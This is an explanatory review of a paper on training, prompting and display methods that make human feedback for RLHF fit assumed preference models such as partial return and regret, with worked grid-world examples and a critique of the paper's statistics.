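# Training people to answer as RLHF assumes: influencing human feedback to fit preference models

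## What a preference model is, and the three that were tested

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of behaviour. People compare examples of a system's behaviour, an algorithm infers a numerical score for good behaviour from their choices, and the system learns to act in ways that raise the score. To infer scores from choices, designers must assume a rule for how people choose, called a preference model. Researchers who find the rule wrong usually look for a better one. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes changing the displays people see, the training they receive and the wording of the question so that their choices fit the rule more closely. Its stated aim is to change how people express what they want without changing what they want.

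The first version of the paper, from January 2025, covers three human studies and two candidate rules. It was written by Stephane Hatgis-Kessell of Stanford, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, Serena Booth of Brown, and Scott Niekum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The expanded version of April 2026, which appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), adds a third rule and two follow-up experiments. It does not list Niekum as an author.

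### From choices to a reward function

In this literature, an agent is anything that acts step by step, such as a simulated robot, a game player or a van on a map. A reward function gives each step a number for how good it is. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action the agent might take in each situation. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. This works well when engineers can write down the reward function, but often they can't. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg: nobody knows how to express a well-scrambled egg as a function of the robot's sensors, though most people would recognise one.

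The researchers showed people pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, called segments, each one to two seconds long. For each pair, a person said which clip was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. A neural network estimated the reward function and was updated using these answers, while the agent trained on the current estimate. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of a person's time was enough for most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks the researchers tried.

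The correcting step is where the assumed rule comes in. Take a candidate reward function r̂ and a pair of segments σ₁ and σ₂. A preference model is a rule that turns these into P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | r̂), the probability that a person with reward function r̂ picks the first segment over the second. The algorithm then looks for the r̂ with the lowest cross-entropy loss:

loss(r̂) = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | r̂) + μ₂ log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁ | r̂) ]

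The sum runs over all the pairs that people judged. If the person chose the first segment, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they chose the second, the values are swapped, and if they judged it a tie, both are 0.5. A choice that the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a choice that it gave probability 0.1 adds about 2.3. Minimising the loss means finding the rewards that make people's actual choices most probable under the model.

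The formula does not specify P, the rule that determines how surprising a preference is, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the loss "under-specified" until someone chooses one. In *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, a talk on the earlier work, Knox (2023) explained the problem with the example of watching whether someone nods when offered an oil change for their car. A nod means yes in most countries but no in Bulgaria, so an observer who uses the wrong rule will infer the opposite of what the person wants, however many nods the observer records.

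The usual way of filling in P has two parts. First, give each segment a score f. Then let the gap between the scores set the odds:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic(f(σ₁) − f(σ₂)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If two segments have equal scores, the probability of choosing either is 0.5. A segment that leads by 1 is chosen with probability 0.73, and one that leads by 3 with probability 0.95. Economists and psychologists call this the Luce-Shepard choice rule. Christiano and colleagues compared it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the better segment is obvious. A noiseless variant always picks the segment with the better score.

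All three preference models in the 2026 paper share the logistic part. They differ only in f, the quantity that people supposedly compare.

### The delivery world

Nearly all the experiments use a small grid world that Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built for an earlier study, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). A delivery van moves one cell at a time, north, south, east or west. It loses 1 point for a cell of plain road and 2 for a cell of brick. Some cells also hold a coin, which adds 1 point, or a roadblock, which subtracts 1. Coins stay in place after the van passes, and a coin can at most cancel the points lost for the road under it. If the van drives into a house or off the edge, it stays where it is and still loses the points for the road surface. The episode ends when the van reaches the goal, which adds 50 points, or hits a sheep, which subtracts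 50.

The designers wanted a world in which people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most cells. They considered this typical of real tasks. It also makes the test harder for any model that assumes people recognise the best option.

Two of the three scores use optimal value. The optimal value of a position, written V(s), is the total reward an agent can expect from there onwards if it acts as well as possible. Two moves from the goal on plain road, V is 49, because the first move loses one point and the second earns the 50 for reaching the goal. Q(s, a) is the total the agent can expect if it first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The difference V(s) − Q(s, a) is the expected reward lost by taking action a instead of the best action.

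### Three scores for a segment

*Partial return* is the sum of the rewards received within the segment:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

This is the score that Christiano and colleagues used, and most later work kept it. Whatever happens after the clip ends counts for nothing.

*Regret* measures how far the decisions in the segment fall short of the best available ones. It adds up what each action throws away:

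regret = Σ [ V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the position at step t and aₜ is the action the agent took there. A segment made only of best actions has regret 0, and any other segment has positive regret. Since less regret is better, f is negative regret.

*Change in expected return* takes the reward received in the segment, adds the best expected reward from where the segment ends, and subtracts the best expected reward from where it began:

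change in expected return = partial return + V(end) − V(start)

A made-up map with the delivery world's rewards shows how far these can diverge. The van is on a single road with the goal five cells ahead. The next three cells are brick, and all the others, including those behind the van, are plain. Entering a brick cell gives −2, entering a plain cell gives −1, and reaching the goal gives +50. The best plan is to drive straight to the goal, so the optimal value of the starting cell is −2 − 2 − 2 − 1 + 50 = 43.

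Path A moves forward three cells over brick, for a partial return of −6. It ends two moves from the goal, where the optimal value is 49. Path B reverses three cells over plain road, for a partial return of only −3, but it ends eight moves from the goal, where the optimal value is 40.

B's partial return is 3 points higher than A's, so the partial return model gives B a probability of about 0.95. Regret reverses the order. A has a regret of 43 − (−6 + 49) = 0, since driving on was the best thing to do. B has a regret of 43 − (−3 + 40) = 6, because each cell in reverse wastes 2 points, one for backing up and one for making up the ground again. The regret model therefore gives A a probability of about 0.998. The change in expected return is 0 for A and −6 for B, which gives the same probability as regret.

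Most people would presumably pick A. The true prices make that choice likely under the regret model but unlikely under the partial return model. With partial return, the loss therefore falls if the estimate moves towards making brick cheaper to drive on than plain road. A sensible answer thus pushes the estimate in the wrong direction, although other choices in the dataset may pull it back.

The exact probabilities depend on the units of reward. Dividing every reward by ten leaves the best route unchanged but lowers the two probabilities to 0.57 and 0.65. The studies therefore fit a scaling factor for each model before comparing how well the models predict people's preferences.

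In the road example, regret and change in expected return are the same number with opposite signs, as they are whenever outcomes are certain. Q(sₜ, aₜ) is then the reward for the step plus the value of the next position, so when the steps are added up, every value in the middle of the segment cancels and only the first and last remain. The equality fails when outcomes depend on chance. In a gamble adapted from a proof in Knox and colleagues, a safe action gives a reward of 0, a risky one gives +9 or −10 at even odds, and nothing happens afterwards. The risky action is worth −0.5 on average, so the safe one is the better decision and the optimal value at the start is 0.

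| What the segment shows | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risky action, wins | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Risky action, loses | −10 | −10 | 0.5 |

The lucky win scores 9 on both partial return and change in expected return, so both of those models make it almost certain to be preferred to the safe action. Its regret is 0.5, the same as the unlucky loss's, because both followed from the same decision. The regret model therefore gives the lucky win only a 0.38 probability of being preferred to the safe action. Knox used a lottery to make the same contrast between the best decision and the best outcome.

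The road example distinguishes only partial return from the other two scores, and the gamble example distinguishes only regret. The first version of the 2025 paper covered only outcomes that were certain, so it did not need a third model.

How much this matters for chatbots is less clear. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most RLHF for large language models treats each response as a single-step decision, which largely removes the differences between the preference models. They expect their approach to help language models most when training covers longer sequences of decisions.

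### What people do without any training in a model

Partial return was the standard assumption for years before anyone checked it closely against people's judgments. Knox and colleagues tested it in the delivery world, in a paper that first circulated in 2022 and appeared in TMLR in 2024. They recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person learned the rules and the prices in dollars, and drove the van around some practice maps, but did not learn a rule for comparing segments. Each then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments. Most segments were three moves long.

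Filtering removed 58 people based on a quiz about the rules and another 35 because they had at some point preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 choices.

The researchers had taught everyone the true reward function, so they could plug it into each model and see how well the model predicted people's choices. The average loss was 0.69 for guessing at 50:50, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. This means the typical probability each model gave to the choice a person made was about 54% for partial return and 56% for regret, compared with 50% for guessing. Regret therefore describes people better, but neither model describes them very well. The sample was designed to include many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how often the choice of model would matter on an ordinary set of clips.

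A second analysis looks more directly at what partial return leaves out by grouping pairs of segments with the same difference in partial return. The partial return model must predict the same split in people's choices for every pair in a group. In the two groups large and varied enough to test, people's choices still correlated with how much each segment had improved or worsened the van's position, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. People were considering where the van ended up as well as what it had earned on the way.

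Because outcomes in this task were certain, the 2022 data cannot distinguish regret from change in expected return. People's choices fit those two models better than partial return, but it remains unclear whether people care about good decisions or good prospects. The wording of the question may also have affected their choices. Knox's slides show it as "Which shows better behavior?", which arguably invites people to judge the driving. For most of their later experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced it with the more neutral "Which path do you prefer?"

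The regret model assumes that people can tell good decisions from bad ones, and that they will favour a good decision with an unlucky result over a bad decision with a lucky one. Knox and colleagues already suspected, regarding the second assumption, that people can express either kind of preference, and "can be influenced by training or the preference elicitation interface". They mentioned this only in passing, in a section of definitions, but the 2025 paper is in effect a test of it.

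### Fitting the model to people, or people to the model

The 2022 study is mostly an example of the descriptive approach: watch how people choose and revise the preference model until it fits. That work continues. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, proposed a model in which a person's choices also depend on what they believe the agent is capable of. (They also asked which beliefs it would be best for people to hold, which is no longer a purely descriptive question.)

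The prescriptive approach keeps the preference model fixed and tries to bring people's answers closer to what it predicts. In the head-movement example, this means asking the Bulgarian to nod for yes, rather than finding out what a nod means in Bulgaria, as a descriptive researcher would. Knox and colleagues listed such methods as future work in 2022, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give two reasons for pursuing them.

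Even an improved preference model will be somewhat wrong, because people differ and their choices depend partly on things nobody can model. When Knox and colleagues fitted separate weights to the 2022 data for the starting value, the partial return and the end value, the loss fell further, from 0.57 to 0.55. The fitted weights were close to those of regret, except that people gave the starting value only about half the weight that regret gives it. Adding a constant chance of random answers, as in the 2017 method, made no difference. Even the most flexible of these models had a loss much closer to that of guessing than to that of perfect prediction. Some of the remaining error must come from inconsistency within or between people, which training might remove but better modelling of the average person would not.

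The second reason would hold even if we knew exactly how everyone chooses. The true rule might be hard to learn from, and designers might prefer choices that follow a different rule that allows simpler algorithms, needs fewer choices or comes with theoretical guarantees. One such guarantee is identifiability, which means that unlimited choices made by the preference model's rule are enough to recover a reward function with the same best behaviour as the one behind the choices.

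No single model has all these advantages. Partial return is by far the easiest to compute with, since the algorithm only has to add up rewards. Regret depends on optimal values, which change every time the estimate of the reward function changes, so in principle the algorithm must solve the whole planning problem again at each step of the fitting. Knox and colleagues used an approximation instead, which worked in the delivery world but was still slower than partial return, and they expected it to be harder to apply in complex domains. They still thought designers should want people to follow the regret model. People already tend to choose in a way that is closer to regret than to partial return, so a designer who targets regret has to change their behavior less.

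## Conformance: how displays, training and question wording changed people's choices

Conformance is how well a preference model predicts people's choices. As in the 2022 study, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught all participants the true reward function and checked each model's predictions against their choices. Each intervention tries to make people follow a particular preference model, called its target preference model. The intervention increases conformance if this model predicts the choices of people who received it better than it predicts the choices of a control group.

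The paper measures conformance in two ways. One is the average cross-entropy loss, which depends on both whether the model was right and how confident it was. The other is noiseless accuracy, the share of people's choices a model predicts correctly if it always picks the segment with the better score. The paper shows the losses only in plots, so the accuracies are easier to compare.

| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention / control) | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, intervention |
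|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score displayed | Partial return | 64 / 50 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Score displayed | Regret | 65 / 50 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different world | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a different world | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question wording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
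| Question wording | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Question wording, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Question wording, random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

The two accuracies in each row can be compared with each other, but not with those in other rows, because the studies used different pairs of segments. Two segments can have equal scores, and people could answer "same", but the paper does not explain how the accuracy measure treats either case. Guessing may therefore score something other than 50%, and following a rule perfectly may score less than 100%.

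### Displaying the score

In the first study, everyone drove the van around practice maps with four figures on the screen: the score so far, the best score possible from the start, the best score possible given the moves already made, and the difference between the last two, which is the regret but was labelled "opportunity cost". Each person then judged 35 to 50 pairs of segments. One group saw each segment's partial return beside it, a second group saw its regret and the two figures used to calculate it, and the control group saw only the segments. Nobody told the first two groups to use the numbers, and all three groups answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?"

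Both displays moved people's choices a long way towards their target (p < 0.01 on both measures). But an interface can display these numbers only if its software already has the reward function, and a designer who had that function would not need to infer it from people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore call this study a proof of concept. It tests whether, and how far, choices can be moved when people have everything they need to follow the rule.

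People do not always choose the option with the higher displayed reward. In a robotics study, *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared animations with each segment's total reward shown above it to help with hard choices. In comparisons like those the paper illustrates, most of them preferred the segment with the lower total. The researchers say this happens because a movement can earn a high reward and still look clumsy or indirect. This is probably less likely in the delivery world, because participants have just learned that the aim is to make money.

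The two versions of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' paper give different group sizes. The 2026 text lists 39 people for partial return, 43 for regret and 42 for the control, while the 2025 text lists 64, 65 and 50. The difference is a second stage of data collection, described in the appendices of both versions, which added 25, 22 and 8 people. The larger numbers, used in the table above, probably describe the data behind the results, because the accuracies are identical in the two versions and the 2026 appendix still gives the smallest of the three datasets as 1,793 choices, the control group's total over both stages.

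The second stage also creates a problem that the paper does not discuss. In its pairs, one segment reaches the goal or a sheep in fewer than three moves and the other runs for the full three, so the better choice is often obvious. These pairs make up 46% of the partial return group's data and 41% of the regret group's, but only 21% of the control group's. If the accuracies cover both stages, some of the rise may come from easier pairs, but not all of it. Even if the control group had agreed with the model on every second-stage pair, giving those pairs the same weight as in the intervention groups would raise the control accuracy to only about 65% for partial return and 67% for regret, leaving gaps of about 10 and 9 points. The display clearly had an effect, but it could be less than half as large as the table suggests.

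The display study's control data also resemble the data from the 2022 study by Knox and colleagues. The control group has 1,793 choices from 50 people, and the 2022 study had 1,812 choices from 50 people. Both studies used Mechanical Turk, paid $5, and accidentally failed to show participants the consent form. Neither paper states that the data are the same, and the totals differ by 19 choices. If the control group was reused, the researchers could not have randomly assigned people to it, although they describe the display study as a random-assignment experiment.

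### Teaching people a rule

For the second study, the researchers recruited people through Prolific, another online marketplace for paid tasks, until each of three groups had ten people who passed the checks. Every group judged the same 500 pairs of segments, with each person judging 50. Both segments in a pair started from the same cell, and most segments consisted of three random moves.

The partial return lesson first introduced partial return, calling it the "score so far". Participants watched it change as they drove, then calculated it for three segments and learned whether they were right. For practice, they then judged six pairs without guidance, read an instruction to choose by the score so far, went through a worked example, and judged six more pairs with feedback on each. The researchers then told them not to base their choices on what the van looked likely to earn later, and gave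 them six final practice pairs, again with feedback.

The regret lesson followed the same plan but involved more arithmetic. Participants first learned the score so far, then the "biggest possible score increase", which is the optimal value of the cell where the segment ends, and finally the sum of the two, the "biggest possible final score". Choosing the higher sum is the same as choosing the lower regret, because the two segments share a starting cell and its value cancels out. This time participants were warned not to pick a path merely because its score so far was higher. Both groups practised on the same pairs, which came from other maps and included cases where the two rules favour different segments.

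Accuracy rose by 22 points for partial return and by 7 for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the lessons did more than teach people the prices. Knowing the prices better would improve the fit of any sensible model, so a group that had only learned them better should have fit both models best, and no group did. The regret model predicted the choices of people trained in partial return worse than it predicted the control group's, as one would expect if learning partial return changed how they chose and moved them away from regret.

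It is harder to tell how much of this came from the lesson, because the groups were also asked different questions. When the real judging began, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group answered "which path has the highest score so far?" and the regret group answered "which path has the highest biggest possible final score". These questions appear in the paper's appendix, but its main text describes the groups as differing only in their training. The paper does not try to separate the effects of the lesson and the question, which it could have done by adding a group that took the lesson and then answered the control group's neutral question.

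The accuracy of 75.5% also seems oddly low, given that these people had just practised adding up three rewards and the changed question asked them which sum was higher. Ties may account for many of the errors, since random three-move paths from the same cell must often earn the same amount.

The checks removed people unevenly. Across the study they excluded 19 of 49 participants: 9 of 19 in the control group, 9 of 19 in the partial return group and only 1 of 11 in the regret group. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they may stop being comparable if one keeps nearly everyone and the others lose almost half. Perhaps the longer regret lesson taught people enough about the map to pass the quiz, or perhaps this was chance, as the numbers are small. Either way, the control group contains only the more attentive half of the people who entered it. If attentive people follow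 regret more closely without any lesson, the 7-point rise understates the effect of training. The paper reports the exclusions but does not consider what they do to the comparison. (For the display study, a data management error destroyed the records, so nobody knows how many people the checks excluded.)

### Using the rule in another world

In practice, designers would have to teach a rule in a world whose rewards they know and then use it in one whose rewards they don't. A follow-up in the 2026 paper tests this. Three new groups of ten took the same lessons with the delivery van, then learned about a spaceship trying to reach Earth. Each move subtracts 5 points in open space and 15 in an asteroid field, a gold nugget adds 3, space junk subtracts 1, and the worst ending subtracts 100 instead of 50. Participants learned these point values and then judged segments from the new world with no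 further practice in the rule.

The partial return lesson carried over, with accuracy 26 points above the control group's. The regret lesson had no visible effect on accuracy, and the loss was slightly but not significantly worse than without it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because regret takes more work to compute than partial return and these participants had to learn both regret and a second world. Survey answers fit this explanation. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), the regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on average, against 1.2 in the partial return group. The regret group also rated themselves lower on how well they could work out the score they had learned, at 4.6 out of 7 against 6.0. Both differences were significant (p < 0.05). The original training study, in which the regret lesson worked, found no significant difference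 on either question.

However, a rating of 2.4 is still on the easy side of the scale. The second question measures whether people thought they could do the calculation, not whether they were tired. The ratings support the broader claim that people found regret harder to apply, but they are weaker evidence of fatigue. If the calculation is the obstacle, a simpler lesson would help more than rest breaks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to judge regret by quick intuition instead of explicit calculation.

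The paper also mentions another explanation: people already choose roughly as regret predicts, so training them in regret can change less. The control group's accuracy of 72.9% is close to the 75.4% that the regret group reached in the original training study. If ties or ordinary mistakes make it hard to score much higher, there was little room for improvement. The paper also states that untrained people in this study conformed to regret more closely than the trained group conformed to partial return. That may be true of the loss, but it is not true of accuracy, which was 72.9% for the untrained people and 86.3% for the trained group. Fatigue and limited room for improvement could both have contributed, and the study was not designed to separate their effects.

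### Changing only the question

Training people takes time, and in many domains they would struggle to learn what partial return means. The third study therefore changed only the question. The control group again answered "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers chose the last two questions by a ranked vote among themselves, rejecting, among others, a question about which path an expert would be more likely to take.

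Each group had nine people. The researchers wanted ten, but they could not find a tenth person for the regret question group who passed the checks before the pool of available participants might have changed. The checks excluded 33 of the 60 people who took part, in similar proportions across the groups.

Asking about immediate outcomes raised accuracy for the partial return model by about 10 points, roughly half the rise in the training study, and significantly improved the loss (p < 0.05). Asking about decision-making had no clear effect for the regret model, with slightly better loss (p = 0.685) but slightly lower accuracy. People asked about immediate outcomes still somewhat considered where the van ended up.

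The last study used the same method in a world with random outcomes, where regret and change in expected return differ. The researchers added tunnels to the delivery map. A van that enters one comes out of another at random, with no extra penalty. On average, this helps a van that is far from the goal and hurts one that is close to it. One group of ten answered the question about decision-making. Another answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the researchers hoped would draw attention to both the reward along the path and the van's position at the end.

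Neither question shifted people significantly towards its own target. Accuracy rose by less than 2 points for change in expected return and fell by almost 5 for regret. But the question aimed at change in expected return made people's choices fit the regret model significantly better than the control group's did. The paper reports p below 0.05 for this result in its main text and p below 0.01 in its appendix. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the effect unintended and take it as evidence that wording can influence choices. The evidence is weak, because they had not predicted the effect and it was the only significant result among the comparisons they reported for this study. The wording is also ambiguous, since "to start with" can mean "at first". The paper's conclusion that rewording moved people towards every target in both worlds relies on small differences in loss. By accuracy, the question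 about decision-making moved people away from regret both times.

### Errors in the reporting, and choices counted as people

The paper's summary table does not always match its appendix. For the regret question in the world without tunnels, the table shows a favourable but non-significant trend in accuracy, but the appendix shows accuracy falling from 69.9% to 68.7%. For partial return in the spaceship world, the table gives p < 0.01 for accuracy, but the appendix gives p = 0.049. The table's caption and the appendix name different statistical tests, which might explain the second mismatch.

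The 0.049 is probably the wrong figure. With close to 500 choices per group, a rise from 60% to 86% should give a p-value far below 0.001 on the appendix's own test. A discrepancy in the original training study is more important. The appendix reports p = 0.0025 for the regret lesson's effect on accuracy, but recalculating from the published percentages and the numbers of choices (491 and 473) gives about 0.03, which is only a little below the usual threshold of 0.05.

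Even the recalculated value assumes that every choice is a separate piece of evidence. In the training study, about 500 choices per group came from ten people. Someone who misunderstands the rule, or ignores it, will do so again and again, so 50 answers from one person contain less information than one answer each from 50 people. A standard correction divides the number of choices by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

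where m is the number of choices per person and ρ is the correlation between two choices by the same person. With m = 50 and a modest ρ of 0.05, the divisor is 3.45, so 500 choices count for about as much as 145 independent ones.

The paper does not report ρ or make this correction, so 0.05 is only an illustration. Training in partial return would still have a clear effect in both worlds if ρ were 0.05 or 0.1. At 0.05, the effects of the regret lesson (p ≈ 0.2) and of asking about immediate outcomes (p ≈ 0.09) would no longer be significant. This problem affects the display study less because it had many more people.

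Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have published their data, and the design of the training study allows a better test. Each set of 50 pairs went to one person in every group, so an analyst could calculate each person's accuracy and compare the ten people in one group with their ten matches in another. Dandekar and colleagues, including Knox and Niekum, later studied whether a video of a car driving well or badly changes people's preferences between other driving clips. They similarly averaged each participant's answers before testing for a difference, with 46 people in each group.

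## Reward functions: when conforming choices help

A designer wants a reward function that makes an agent behave well, and choices that fit the assumed preference model better do not guarantee one. The improvement in fit might come from pairs that give the algorithm little information, or the model might be unable to recover the right behaviour from any number of choices. In each study, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore also tested whether reward functions learned from the influenced choices led to better driving than those learned from the control group's choices.

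### How the test works

The learning algorithm never sees the true reward function, which the researchers use only to score the result.

1. They split a group's choices at random into equal parts and treat each part as a separate training set. Groups within a study first lose choices at random until all are as small as the smallest: 1,793 choices in the display study, 473 in the training study and 434 in the wording study.
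2. For each training set, they fit a reward function by minimising the cross-entropy loss, with the target preference model as the assumed rule.
3. They compute the best policy for the fitted reward function.
4. They calculate how much that policy would earn on average under the true reward function, over all starting cells. They rescale the result so that random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1.
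5. They count the share of training sets that lead to a score above 0.9, which they call near-optimal, and repeat the procedure with ten random splits.

(The printed formula for step 4 divides by the best possible earnings, which gives the best policy a score of exactly 1 only if random driving earns nothing. Presumably the divisor should be the gap between the best and random earnings.)

The learning problem is much easier than in most RLHF. The fitted reward function is a weighted sum of six known features of the map, so the algorithm only has to find the six weights.

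Fitting the regret model also requires the optimal values for every candidate reward function, which the researchers approximate. They start with a fixed set of policies, each suited to a randomly generated reward function. For each policy and starting cell, they calculate successor features, which are the expected counts of events such as crossing brick, passing a coin or reaching the goal. Multiplying these counts by the candidate rewards gives each policy's value without new planning, and a smoothed maximum over the policies approximates the optimal value. The approximation will be too low if none of the policies suits the candidate reward function.

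### Most interventions helped, but not always through conformance

| Intervention | Target model | Did choices fit the target clearly better? | Were near-optimal results more common? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score displayed | Partial return | Yes | Yes, except for a tie at the largest training size |
| Score displayed | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | Yes | No, less common |
| Training | Regret | Yes | Yes |
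| Training, then a different world | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different world | Regret | No | Yes |
| Question wording | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Question wording | Regret | No | Yes |
| Question wording, random tunnels | Change in expected return | No | Yes |
| Question wording, random tunnels | Regret | No | Mixed: better with large training sets, equal or worse with small ones |

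Eight of the ten comparisons favour the intervention. The paper concludes that all "training-based interventions resulted in learning more aligned reward functions", but this holds for only three of the four training conditions. Its own summary table marks the fourth, training towards partial return in the delivery world, as having the opposite effect.

Better conformance to the preference model does not explain all the results. Three of the eight successes in improving reward functions came without a clear rise in conformance. In one of them, the regret lesson in the spaceship world, people's choices fit the regret model no better than the control group's but still produced near-optimal reward functions more often. The partial return lesson clearly raised conformance in the delivery world but made the learned reward functions worse.

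Average conformance may be the wrong thing to measure. Some pairs give the algorithm much more information than others, so a lesson could improve answers on those pairs while leaving the average unchanged. The type of error could matter too, because scattered mistakes tend to cancel out, while consistent ones push the estimate in one direction. The spaceship result is compatible with either explanation, so it supports the claim that training can help but not that it helps by raising conformance.

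It could also be chance. The researchers judged all these comparisons by looking at curves and ran no significance tests. The ten random splits make the curves smoother, but they reuse the same choices from the same nine or ten people in each group of the training and wording studies. At the largest training size, each split has only one training set, and all ten splits contain nearly the same choices. Resampling people instead of individual choices would better show how much the curves might change with new participants.

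The display study has a different problem. Pairs in which one segment ends early made up a much larger share of the partial return group's pairs than of the control group's. Knox and colleagues designed such pairs in 2022 specifically to help the partial return model learn. A training set of 20 choices would contain about nine of them in the partial return group and four in the control group. The partial return group's advantage with small training sets could therefore come partly from the pairs it saw rather than the display.

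### Why perfect partial return choices can still mislead

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the failure of partial return training to a lack of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited choices that follow partial return may not be enough to recover the best behaviour.

Suppose we add 2 to every reward in the delivery world. A move on plain road now earns 1 point instead of losing 1, and reaching the goal earns 52. Every three-move segment gains 6 points, so the differences between segments stay the same, and so does the probability of every choice. But the van's best behaviour is now to drive back and forth on plain road forever, earning a point per move, and never deliver anything. The researchers' planning step slightly discounts later rewards, by a factor of 0.999 per move, but the endless drive is still worth 1,000 points.

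Choices between segments of equal length cannot rule out this reward function. Comparing a segment that ends after two moves with one that runs for three can help, because the added constant gives the longer segment 2 more points. In the 2022 study, before Knox and colleagues collected such pairs, reward functions learned with partial return always led to driving worse than random, while those learned with the regret model on the same data always led to near-optimal driving.

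Partial return can also fail for reasons unrelated to episode length. The earlier gamble had an even chance of winning 9 or losing 10, so the safe action was better. If the prize is 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average and is better. Someone who follows partial return without error ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss third in both cases, so it is impossible to tell from their choices which action is best. Change in expected return has the same weakness here, because it ranks the three outcomes in the same order.

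Errors in people's choices can help an algorithm infer the reward function. Under the logistic rule, a person would pick the safe action over the win about once in 8,000 choices when the prize is 9, and about once in 60,000 when it is 11. With enough data, an algorithm could tell the two prizes apart by how often people make this error. Knox and colleagues call this reliance on noise of a very specific form "an undesirable crutch".

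They also show that partial return can fail even when nothing in the environment is random. Suppose an agent can leave by a direct exit that loses 3 points or by a two-move detour that loses 1 point per move. The detour is better, but if each of its moves lost 2 points, the direct exit would be better. Comparing single-move segments can't distinguish these cases, because the exit move loses more points than either detour move in both.

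Regret passes all these tests. Knox and colleagues proved in 2022 that it is identifiable if the dataset contains every possible pair of segments of a given length infinitely many times, every choice follows the regret model, and the algorithm finds a reward function with the lowest possible loss. A segment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is a best action, so the segments that no other segment beats are the ones made entirely of best actions. Together they reveal all the best actions in every position, and therefore every best policy, though not the exact rewards. The proof holds with or without random error, provided that people are always more likely to choose the lower-regret segment and equally likely to choose either when the regrets are equal.

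Regret's advantage seems to carry over to finite datasets. Knox and colleagues generated 100 random delivery worlds and had each model learn from choices it had produced itself, which shows what perfect conformance would achieve. Regret led to near-optimal driving in more worlds than partial return did at every dataset size. At least in worlds like these, a designer would therefore do better by getting people to follow regret perfectly than by getting them to follow partial return perfectly.

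### Adding fifty pairs

To check their explanation, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 pairs to each group's data from the training study. In each added pair, one segment reached the goal in fewer than three moves and the other ran for three moves without ending. The partial return model, rather than a person, chose the winner of each pair using the true reward function.

With the added pairs, the partial return model produced near-optimal driving more often for every group and every training size. Results for the regret model barely changed, as expected if the pairs fix a problem that the regret model doesn't have. This is good evidence that missing pairs caused at least part of the failure. Because the control group's results improved too, the improvement is not evidence that the partial return lesson helps once the pairs are present.

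In the original data, 72 of the 500 pairs included an early ending, but the choice of remedy suggests that too few of these endings were at the goal. Under partial return, preferring two moves to the goal over three ordinary moves tends to lower the algorithm's estimate of the value of ordinary driving, while preferring to avoid an early crash into a sheep tends to raise it. Data with many sheep crashes and few goals could therefore produce a reward function that favors endless driving.

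A designer could not copy this repair exactly, because the labels came from the reward function that the procedure is meant to find. But a designer who knows where episodes end could show people the same kind of pair and ask them to choose, as Knox and colleagues did in 2022. People trained in partial return would probably judge these easy pairs correctly.

### When the wrong model gives good results

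In the training study, when training sets were larger, the partial return model learned better reward functions from people trained in regret than from people trained in partial return, even though the partial return training matched the model. Identifiability alone does not explain this result.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer a possible reason in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. Both models add up a number for each step of a segment and compare the totals. Under partial return, the number is the step's reward. Under regret, it is the step's optimal advantage (its negated regret), which is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. An algorithm that assumes partial return but receives regret-based choices will therefore learn the optimal advantage and treat it as reward.

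Mistaking the advantage for a reward is harmless if the advantage is learned exactly. On the single road from the earlier example, driving towards the goal would earn 0 per move and reversing would earn −2. The best total from any cell is 0, and the van can get it only by taking a best action every time, so the best policies are the same as under the true reward. Learning may also be faster, because the immediate reward already accounts for how each action affects the van's later rewards.

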